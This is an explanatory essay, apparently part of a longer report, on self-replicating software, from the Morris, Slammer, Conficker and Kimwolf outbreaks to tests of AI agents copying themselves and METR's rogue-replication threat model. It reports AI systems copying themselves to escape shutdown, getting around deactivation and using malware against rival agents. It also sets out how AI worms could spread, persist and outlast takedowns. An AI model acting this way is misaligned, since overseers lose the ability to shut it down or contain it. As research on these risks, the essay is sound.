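Staff at Berkeley noticed the worm soon after 10 p.m. and began working out how it spread. By about 5 a.m. they had interim defences, but distributing them was difficult because defenders relied on the network that the worm was clogging. Morris had telephoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the message took more than 24 hours to get through. At Purdue University, Spafford could not read his mail because the machines were overloaded. Many sites disconnected from the network for safety, the sort of collective response that Brown and Duguid recommend, but this also stopped them from receiving the fix.

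The defenders lost more time because they communicated poorly. On the afternoon of 3 November, Purdue found that the worm was using another route to reinfect machines that had the first patch. Berkeley and MIT had known about this weakness for 12 hours but had not publicised it. Even so, volunteers cleared the worm from most sites within two days. GAO found no permanent damage.

Legal action did not help end the outbreak. A judge sentenced Morris in May 1990, a year and a half later. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin reported that the sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine.

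### Slammer

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked computers running a Microsoft database program. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports at least 75,000 infected machines. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected more than 359,000 machines but spread more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes.

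Slammer chose internet addresses at random, and a rough calculation shows why it grew so fast. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each copy therefore found victims at this rate:

r = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 per second

The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 10 seconds. The measured time is slightly shorter, which fits the researchers' suspicion that more machines were vulnerable than they were able to count.

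The logistic equation treats the growth rate and the ceiling K as separate quantities, but for a worm that searches at random, the number of vulnerable machines sets both. Ten times as many vulnerable machines would raise the ceiling tenfold and cut the doubling time to a tenth. A replicator that learned to run on more kinds of computer could therefore spread faster early on and reach a larger final population. Patching a machine removes one potential victim and slows the worm's search for the others.

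Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, but many owners had not installed it. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, mainly because its copies were competing for network capacity. They then ran out of machines to infect. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did not limit infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

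Slammer's author also made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so each copy could try only part of the internet. Because different copies covered different parts, the mistakes protected few computers, but they made it harder for researchers to count the infections.

Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but it led to cancelled flights, disrupted part of Bank of America's cash-machine network, and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Joy had judged in 2000 that runaway messages would at worst disable a machine or a network. This was roughly accurate about what Slammer did to computers, but it did not account for the effects on people who relied on them.

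### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the weakness it first used. By some estimates it infected 15 million computers at its peak, as Schwartz (2011) reports in *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*. It linked the infected computers into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that act together. They checked a changing list of domain names, where the worm's makers could leave new instructions.

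Defenders worked out the domain names in advance and blocked or registered them, which took an alliance called the Conficker Working Group. Route Fifty (2011), a news site for local officials, describes the group as more than 30 companies, internet registrars, universities and government agencies, including the FBI. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information about the worm's makers.

The makers changed the worm in response. *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report by ICANN, which coordinates internet names, records a new version in early 2009 that generated 50,000 names a day, up from 250 in the early versions, and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. In April another version reached machines that already had the worm. From 3 May this version removed itself, but it left the network between the machines in place.

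The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the Department of Homeland Security, assessed the effort against Conficker. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the review concluded that the alliance's biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers. The alliance also failed to identify who was responsible. Millions of machines still had the worm in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011).

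A patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it, and removing an existing infection takes further work. Without instructions, Conficker did little that an owner would notice, so many owners probably saw no reason to act. The alliance had left most copies in place but cut them off from the people directing them. This prevented much of the potential harm because the worm could not make plans on its own.

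### Kimwolf

The largest recent outbreaks mostly involve cheap household devices. Kimwolf, a botnet active since at least August 2025, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, mainly unofficial Android television boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026). Its operators use the boxes to flood websites with traffic and to sell access to their owners' internet connections.

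Kimwolf may not be a worm in the strict sense, because its growth seems to depend on people running a scanning system. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) describes how this system finds vulnerable devices and installs the software on them through commercial networks of household connections. On 27 December 2025, IPIDEA, one of the companies whose networks the operators had exploited, closed off the route they were using. This did not help boxes that were already infected, which Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises owners to wipe or destroy.

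Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet* reports that after repeated takedowns of their servers, the operators began on 12 December to store the servers' addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain is a public record spread over many computers, so no single company can delete an entry.

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026) alleges that Kimwolf had issued more than 25,000 attack commands. An arrest followed in May. But *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a seventh version had been running since February, a month before the seizure, and looked up its server addresses on the Ethereum blockchain.

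### Speed of spread and speed of response

| Case | Machines | Time to spread | Human response | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | About 100 | One night | Next morning | Built-in stop message |
| Morris | Up to 6,000 | Hours | Interim fixes in about 12 hours | Immune machine types, disconnection, patches |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | About 10 minutes | Filters within an hour | Lack of network capacity and new targets |
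| Conficker | Up to 15 million | Months | Alliance within about three months | Blocked names, though infections persisted |
| Kimwolf | More than 2 million | Months | Takedowns within about four months | A closed route, seizures and an arrest, though it was still active in August 2026 |

Defenders did not do best against the slowest of these. They responded too late to prevent most of the Morris and Slammer infections, but those outbreaks soon faded. They had months to respond to Conficker and Kimwolf, and both still outlasted the response.

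Defenders would have had to act about two minutes after Slammer's release to stop it at half its eventual size. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work at that speed. Xerox's worm watcher was an early example, but it protected only one organisation's computers. An automatic defence covering the whole internet could do serious harm by mistake, which was Joy's objection to a shield against nanotechnology. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because few essential services used the same type of traffic. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm.

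### Why none became a catastrophe

Defenders had to understand only one copy of each worm, since the rest worked the same way. By 5 a.m. on 4 November 1988, about 36 hours after the Morris worm's release, a group at MIT had turned the whole program back into readable code. Neither that worm nor Slammer could acquire new abilities, and Slammer used the 75,000 machines it had reached only to send out more copies of itself. None of these programs had a goal that would have given it a reason to resist removal.

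Their makers' choices also limited the damage. GAO said that a few changes to the Morris worm could have caused widespread damage. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher who studied Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. A program can do that without any intelligence. Wiping 75,000 database servers would have been a disaster for many organisations, but the direct damage would still have been limited to machines with the weakness Slammer exploited.

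The less reassuring explanation is that defenders coped only because the replicators were simple. Conficker and Kimwolf lend this some support. Both had human operators who watched what defenders did and changed the software or the servers in response, which the programs could not do themselves, and these two outbreaks lasted longest. Five cases cannot prove that the operators were the reason. The later botnets also had more machines to exploit, and many of the owners never installed updates. If a worm driven by an AI model could make such changes itself, defenders would have no link to human operators to cut.

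Simplicity also helped the worms spread. Slammer was just 376 bytes long, while the weights of a large AI model take up many gigabytes, so a worm that carried them could not spread nearly as fast. It would have to make up for this by finding more ways into computers or staying hidden longer.

Worms may be able to stay hidden more easily than these cases suggest. People noticed Morris and Slammer mainly because the worms overloaded computers and networks. Moore and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated worm could stop spreading once it had infected every vulnerable machine and lie dormant until later. They estimate that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

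## Language models that copy themselves in tests

A worm directed by an AI model could change its methods without human operators. Building one would require a model that can copy itself from one computer to another, and several research groups have tested for this on machines they control. Most of the tests measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, and provide much less evidence about whether it would try unasked.

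### What a copy consists of

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A working copy of an AI agent has four parts:

- the weights, which take up anything from a few gigabytes for a small model to more than a terabyte for a very large one;
- software, including one program that runs the model and another that carries out its commands and reports back the results;
- instructions, the text that sets the agent's task, along with any notes it has kept;
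- a machine with enough memory and processing power.

The first three are files, which computers copy exactly without interpreting them, just as von Neumann's copier copies its description. Getting the files to run on a new machine is harder, because the machine may have a different processor or an old operating system, or lack the necessary software. People who install models themselves can lose hours to such problems.

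*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of self-replication that covers most of what a test must show. Without human help, the system must create a working copy that does everything the original does and does not depend on it. The last condition rules out most commercial models. An agent can start another agent that uses the same commercial model, but the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off both agents at once. Pan and colleagues therefore tested open-weight models.

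Their definition covers only one generation. Whether a population would grow also depends on how long copies last and how many suitable machines they can reach.

### Copying to a machine that the researchers supplied

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 systems ten times each. Each system had access to its own files and a passkey for requesting a second virtual machine on the same physical server. The researchers told it to replicate itself there but gave it no procedure. It had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, find and install missing software, and start the programs in the right order. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent program were running on the second machine and the copy answered a greeting. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours.

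Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to do better. The correlation was 0.69, so the scores accounted for about half the variation in results.

Ten trials are too few to measure these rates precisely. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate between about 35 and 93 percent. A system that failed all ten times could still have a true rate as high as 26 percent, so the 21 systems that never succeeded may still have been able to copy themselves.

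The Fudan group had earlier published a smaller test of two models. *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, an article on the Czech technology site Živě.cz, reports that one model copied itself 50 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. It also describes a failure in which a model tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer, and so shut itself down.

These tests made copying easier because the systems did not have to break in, earn money or hide from anyone, and the second machine had a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The copies had the same weights and software as the originals, so they could probably have copied themselves again onto another machine prepared the same way, but their replies to a greeting do not prove that they could.

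The UK AI Security Institute instead tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and other resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and found that they posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. The models could rent cloud computers, for example, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

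The institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

It is hard to tell from a model's results on separate tasks how well it would do the whole job. If copying took ten steps and a model completed each one 90 percent of the time, it would complete all ten without a failure only about 35 percent of the time, though it would do better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again. A model could also pass the Fudan test but fail to persist outside a test environment because it could not pay for computers or keep its copies running.

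Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models and judged them far from self-replication. Pan's team attributes those results to the companies' agent software, which they think failed to bring out what the models could do. But the tests also differed. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan researchers gave their systems the passkey.

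### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a test in which models had to break into the target machine first. Each target ran a web application with a known type of weakness. The model had to find a way in, install the necessary software, transfer a set of weights and start a working copy.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each succeeded in 33 percent. An older and larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 percent.

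Opus's figure is the highest but fits the definition of self-replication least well, because Opus installed another model's weights. Anthropic does not release its own models' weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, so its lower figure is the better measure of self-replication.

The difference matters more with each generation. Suppose Opus installed a model that could copy itself 33 percent of the time. Opus's 81 percent success rate would apply only to the first step, so the chance of two successful steps in a row would be 0.81 × 0.33, or about 27 percent, and the chance of three would be about 9 percent. But a copy could make more than one attempt. If it tried four similar machines before someone removed it, with a 33 percent chance of success on each, its reproduction number would be about 1.3, enough for a population to grow.

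Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to the next across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The team gave it only one instruction, at the start, and stopped the experiment after three steps, while the last copy was still running.

The website Live in the Future lists several ways the test favoured the attacker. A competent administrator would have fixed the weaknesses, the researchers explicitly told the models to replicate, and the software carried out every command without human approval. The targets also had GPUs that could run the models. A rogue agent would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough, and the test does not measure how many exist.

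### A worm that works out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm spreads across a whole network. The team, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built the worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. They released it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, each for seven days without human help.

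On average the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. It went through five generations in a typical run and seven in the longest. Counting the original, the number of copies doubled about every day and a half on average, though the worm presumably spread faster at first and slowed down as it ran out of easy targets.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives success rates for each step of the attack in his newsletter. The worm found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited them about 53 percent of the time, and copied itself about 88 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 37 percent for a complete attack. The worm reached more than 37 percent of the network, presumably because it had a week and could return to machines where it had failed. Clark also notes that it had ready-made tools to help with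 copying, so the 88 percent partly reflects the researchers' programming.

The most important result is that Guan and colleagues' worm chose its attacks after examining each machine, whereas the Morris worm and Slammer relied on fixed methods. Their worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. The patch that would have stopped WannaCry had been available for about two months when that worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Owners have much less time to install patches against a worm that can turn a warning into an attack within days.

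This kind of autonomy could increase the maximum number of machines a worm can infect, because a machine patched against one weakness may still be attacked through another. But the researchers had planted a weakness in every machine, so the 62 percent is a share of vulnerable machines. The share would be lower among ordinary, well-maintained machines.

The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. A real attacker would want those features, so omitting them makes the test less realistic in a way that favours defenders. Without them, such a worm would probably not run undisturbed for a week on a monitored network.

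Only machines with a suitable GPU run the worm's model, and copies on weaker devices send their questions to those machines. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine controls the worm, so removing one does not stop it. But if only a few machines on a network can run the model, defenders who secure those machines would leave all the other copies without a model to use.

Earlier researchers had dismissed models this small as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues think the models mostly lacked information rather than reasoning ability, so they wrote software that supplies the missing information at each stage. If they are right, a model that fails a test may still succeed with better software around it. Pan and colleagues made a similar argument about the companies' tests. The result also depends heavily on the skill of the people who wrote the software, which Guan and colleagues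 have withheld from the public. They plan to give vetted researchers access, but until then few outsiders can check the result.

### Fifteen television boxes

All earlier tests used powerful hardware, which limits where copies can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether copies could run on cheap household devices instead. Both work on the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of AI. They tested different parts of the process in separate experiments.

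In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get another small model running on nine kinds of hardware and succeeded on eight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the hardware ranged from a small hobbyist board to Apple computers and data-centre chips. An ordinary worm fails on hardware its author did not plan for, so this result is evidence that an AI-driven worm could run on more types of machine.

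The second experiment used 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box could hold a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split the model's layers among the boxes. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and handled two layers, and people, not a model, did the splitting and installation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

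This is slow but still fast enough for replication. If an agent had to produce 100,000 tokens to make one copy, a figure chosen only for illustration, generating the tokens alone would take three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to have a doubling time of days.

华尔街见闻 also describes a calculation about Kimwolf, the television-box botnet. Two million boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At the measured speed, the copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. The site gives a figure of 80,000, which it equates to 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. All the copies combined would therefore have less computing power than a small AI company. They could still be a nuisance to remove, but they would be poorly suited to work that needs a lot of fast computation.

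The groups would also be fragile, because each box holds layers that the model cannot run without. 华尔街见闻 says that unplugging any one box would make no difference to the network, which is true of the network as a whole but not of the group that box belongs to. If every box had a 1 percent chance of being unplugged on a given day, half the groups would lose at least one box within five days. Copies would have to keep finding replacement boxes or store spare layers, which would compete with making new copies.

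The third experiment tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. An agent started on one machine and had to reach the others, transfer files, get a model running on each, and start the next agent. GLM-5.2, a very large Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence.

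The machines had an entry point that required no login, which made the test much easier than a real attack. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the test machines were too small for it. The model it installed on them, Llama 3.1 8B, has about a hundredth as many parameters.

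### Notes that later copies inherit

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether copies could learn from one another. When an agent failed to get a model running on an unfamiliar device, a new agent took over with the earlier agents' notes, including what they had tried and what had gone wrong. According to 华尔街见闻, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 45 percent of the time in the first generation and between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. The model's weights did not change between generations, only the text that accompanied them.

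The researchers also let the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, for help. This did not improve the small model's results, apparently because it could not work out what to ask when it was stuck.

In Lamarckian inheritance, named after the naturalist who proposed it, offspring inherit traits that a parent acquired during its life. This plays little part in animal evolution, because offspring mostly inherit genes that the parent's experience has not changed. But when an agent's descendants inherit its notes, it can solve a problem and pass the solution to all of them.

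Even a modest improvement in the success rate could determine whether a population of copies grows. Suppose each copy gets into two new devices before someone removes it, and the only difficulty is getting the model to run there. At a success rate of 45 percent, the reproduction number is 0.9 and the population dies out. At 61 percent it is 1.2 and at 84 percent it is 1.7, so in both cases the population would grow without any change to the model's weights.

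The experiment is only a first indication, because it covered six generations and one kind of problem, and the researchers' software passed on the notes. In a real outbreak, copies would be spread across many networks and might not be able to share what they learned. Wrong notes would also pass to later copies, which could repeat a mistake that a fresh agent would have avoided. Notes that help with installing software might not help against defenders who keep changing their methods, a harder problem that matters more to whether a population of copies survives.

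### Whether people could clean up faster than it spread

An outbreak that takes days to double spreads far more slowly than Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, so ordinary clean-up methods could work against it. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Zhou and Freeman compare it with Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92 percent of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers.

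If devices leave the botnet at a steady rate, a 92 percent loss in 14 days under quarantine is about 16.5 percent a day. That is enough to offset the growth of a worm population that doubles every 3.8 days and to shrink a slower one. The 74 percent loss with no action is about 9 percent a day, which offsets a doubling time of 7.2 days. "A doubling time of days" is therefore too imprecise to show whether quarantine would work. If the worm doubled every three days, it would outgrow the quarantine, while at five days it would shrink under quarantine but grow if nothing were done.

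These thresholds are only a rough guide. The Mirai rates describe households whose providers took part, and many providers would not. Mirai was also a simple program that did not react to being removed. Copies that learned to reinfect cleaned devices would lower the effective cleanup rate.

Providers could look for the large uploads needed to copy a model's weights. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, a 26-billion-parameter model compressed to one byte per parameter would take about three hours to send. GLM-5.2, at over a terabyte, would take more than four and a half days. Television boxes often download several gigabytes in an evening but have little reason to upload that much. Zhou and Freeman mention that each copy of a worm could instead download the weights from a public website. The website's operator could then block the downloads.

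Manufacturers can help against any kind of worm by selling fewer vulnerable devices. British rules, for example, now ban default passwords that are easy to guess.

### Whether Anthropic showed self-replication

Critics responded to the study within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had designed the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

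Whether a test shows self-replication depends mainly on what the model installs:

| Test | Model that did the work | Model it installed | How it got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 32 open-weight models | Itself | Researchers supplied a passkey | 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials |
| Palisade | Claude Opus 4.6 | A different model | Planted weakness | 81 percent of attempts |
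| Palisade | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | Planted weakness | 33 percent of attempts |
| Guan and colleagues | Open-weight model on one GPU | Itself, on machines with a suitable GPU | Planted weaknesses | 62 percent of machines in a week |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Entry point with no login | All eight machines in four of five trials |

Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. If someone had switched off its server, the copies of Llama would have stayed where they were, and nothing in the study suggests that they could have kept spreading on their own. He is also right that the test involved no hacking, since the machines had no security to break through. But his claim of "no agency" goes too far. GLM-5.2 worked through a long series of steps and dealt with problems on unfamiliar machines without human direction, which is the kind of autonomy that matters for a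 worm.

Tom's Hardware explains that models small enough to fit on cheap devices cannot yet complete the sequence, which only larger models can do reliably. NDTV quotes Zhou and Freeman as acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Some critics suspect exaggeration for commercial reasons. The Register accused Anthropic in a headline of conjuring up a threat that does not exist yet, and Futurism had already described the company's warnings about an earlier model as hype. An AI company can gain if people believe its technology is powerful, and if rules burden competitors who release open-weight models. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a month earlier that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet.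 The experiments come nowhere near supporting that, because they did not involve spreading through commercial data centres, and two million television boxes would have the computing power of a few dozen chips.

The suspicion is a good reason to discount the company's forecasts, but a weaker reason to discount its measurements. Anthropic used open-weight models and machines that anyone can buy, so other researchers can repeat most of the work. Groups in Shanghai and Toronto that have no Anthropic products to sell have also reported that small models can copy themselves in favourable conditions.

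### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match the performance of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, on their test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate.

Self-replicating AI was still a forecast at the end of October 2026. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, a feature published on 31 October by the technology site Engadget, Bonifacic (2026) described it as a future that Anthropic expects soon and added that the threat "is less novel than it seems".

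Other results make the forecast plausible. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, had already copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts in May, and Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a model small enough for one GPU. So small models can copy themselves when they have good hardware, suitable software and vulnerable targets. They have not yet done it on devices as weak as a television box.

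A small model passing the test by December would not mean that a worm can spread through people's homes. The model would also have to get past real security, work while producing only one word every few seconds, and keep each group of unreliable devices together long enough to create more than one new group. Household devices will probably get faster, which would ease some of these problems, but the forecast covers only improvement in the models.

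### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, people supplied the goal of self-replication. Pan and colleagues told their models to replicate, as did Palisade. Guan and colleagues built a worm, and Zhou and Freeman planted an agent whose job was to spread. The success rates therefore apply only to models already trying to copy themselves and don't measure how often a model would start trying on its own.

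There is some evidence about whether language models are inclined to copy themselves, but all of it comes from situations that researchers arranged. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself to another machine without being told to. In a separate scenario, they told systems to avoid being shut down, and some succeeded. Because those systems were following an instruction, the second scenario tested ability rather than inclination. The first is more worrying, but the researchers had made copying possible and given the system an obvious reason to do it. It shows that a model can copy itself without being told to, but not that it often would.

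Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions a similar test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down, as well as tests in which models got around attempts to deactivate them. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each had orders to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, so none could finish while the others kept working. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. This was not an attempt to escape, since only the malware copied itself, but the agents did use replication as a means to an ordinary goal, and a misaligned system might come to use it in the same way.

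Tests like these can catch a common tendency but not a rare one. The expected number of unprompted copies is:

copies = N × p × s

N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, p is the chance that a task leads to an attempt at copying, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose agents around the world carry out 100 million tasks a day, one in a billion leads to an attempt, and a third of the attempts succeed. Agents would then copy themselves about once a month. A researcher who ran a thousand trials and saw no attempts could conclude only that p was probably below 0.3 percent, which is three million times the rate in this example.

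Developers can keep s low for the models they host by guarding the weights, since a model cannot copy weights it cannot reach. Ability tests such as RepliBench are therefore useful even when a model shows no sign of trying to copy itself. Guarding the weights does not work for open-weight models.

Someone who wants to release a worm that runs on an open-weight model does not need a model that tends to spread on its own. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that host models can block users, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing. Guan and colleagues point out that no company could cut off their worm, because it did not use any company's service.

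The person has to give the agent a purpose only once, because the instructions are part of what the agent copies. In Palisade's chain, the second and third copies continued without new instructions. A worm of this kind would start as deliberate misuse and could then continue even if its maker no longer wanted it to. Its purpose might also change, since each copy could add to the notes that the next one reads. The six generations in Zhou and Freeman's test are too few to show whether copies would keep to their original instructions over hundreds of generations.

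## Populations of AI agents outside human control

Researchers use the term rogue replication for the spread of AI agents that copy themselves and obtain resources outside any human's control. To keep running, these agents would need computers and a way to pay for them. Since 2023, researchers have asked what would happen if agents could manage this alone. Nobody has reported a population of such agents. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company without authorisation, which shows how much a large group of agents can do even if none escapes.

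### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The idea took shape at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named it "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. By their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things without human help:

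- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition of ARA does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this out so that the test would still be useful if someone else leaked or stole the weights. A well-guarded model could therefore be capable of ARA but never escape.

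They worried mainly that nobody could put limits on what such a system might do. A developer usually judges a model by short tests. Outside human control, the model might have years to work and "thousands or millions of copies", which could spend their income on more copies, retrain themselves or train more capable successors. Even crude activities such as blackmail could then do significant harm. The paper offers the number of copies as an illustration of how much could change, not as a forecast, and does not calculate how many could survive.

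Agents tested in 2023 were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks that they considered easier than ARA. Between them, the agents completed only four of the tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call, listing popular BBC articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. One agent, assigned to trick a student who had agreed to take part into giving up a university password, researched a different person with the same name. Another, assigned to make sure that its own software would always restart, issued a command that would have shut itself down if that software had been running on the same machine.

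The researchers overrode the models' refusals, so the tests measured ability rather than inclination. They concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) but that the next generation might not be. Further training had already made a difference in their tests, as the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version.

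Anthropic adapted the idea and, according to Pan and colleagues, gave more weight to offensive abilities, such as exploiting weaknesses in software and deceiving people.

### METR's scenario of 2024

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, describes how a population of rogue AI agents could form. A developer releases a model's weights, or someone leaks or steals them, and an agent starts running that no person controls. It earns money or takes over computers, and uses these to run more copies of itself. The copies survive attempts to shut them down, and eventually there are enough of them to do serious damage.

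METR found no decisive barrier to any of this. As a source of income, it considered email fraud in which criminals pose as a company's manager or supplier and ask for a payment. It estimated that agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of that market.

As a rough estimate, agents with $200 million a year to spend could rent about 11,400 suitable chips at $2 an hour each, or about $17,500 a year. If each chip ran ten agents at once, the population would be about 114,000. On METR's assumptions, the agents could afford a population in the thousands, but one in the millions would need more money or much cheaper models. METR also estimated that gaming graphics cards made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models, so the agents would not depend entirely on large data centres.

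The income estimate does not show that the population would ever get that big. To grow, each agent has to earn more than it costs to run. If it earns w dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour and needs s dollars to start another copy, the time it takes to afford one is:

t = s / (w − c)

An agent that earns $3 an hour, costs $2 an hour to run and needs $1,500 for a new copy must save for 1,500 hours, so the population doubles about every two months. With earnings of $12 an hour, the population doubles in about six days, and with earnings of $2 it doesn't grow.

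Competition would push the agents' earnings down towards their costs. Anyone else with the same model could offer the same work, and a lawful business would avoid the expense of hiding and of replacing machines that defenders had shut down. Agents might do better in crime, where lawful businesses do not compete, but human criminals could run the same model. Agents that stole computing power would save on rent, but the owners would try to remove them, as they do with botnets.

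### Why shutdown might be impractical

METR expected a competent population of AI agents to spread across many sites. After talking to specialists, it concluded that the agents could probably keep most of their computers hidden from the authorities. Governments could not simply turn off the data centres that might be hosting copies, because banks, hospitals and much of the economy use them too.

This is a good argument that defenders might never find the last copy, but they could hold the population down without finding it. In the example with a two-month doubling time, they would need to remove only about 1.1 percent of the copies a day to stop growth. With a six-day doubling time, they would need to remove about 10 percent a day, which is much harder if most copies are hidden. Whether shutdown fails therefore depends heavily on how profitable the agents are, which nobody has measured.

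METR nonetheless said it was not prioritising this scenario. It still thought some of the abilities involved, such as adapting to new challenges, were important to test because they could add to other dangers.

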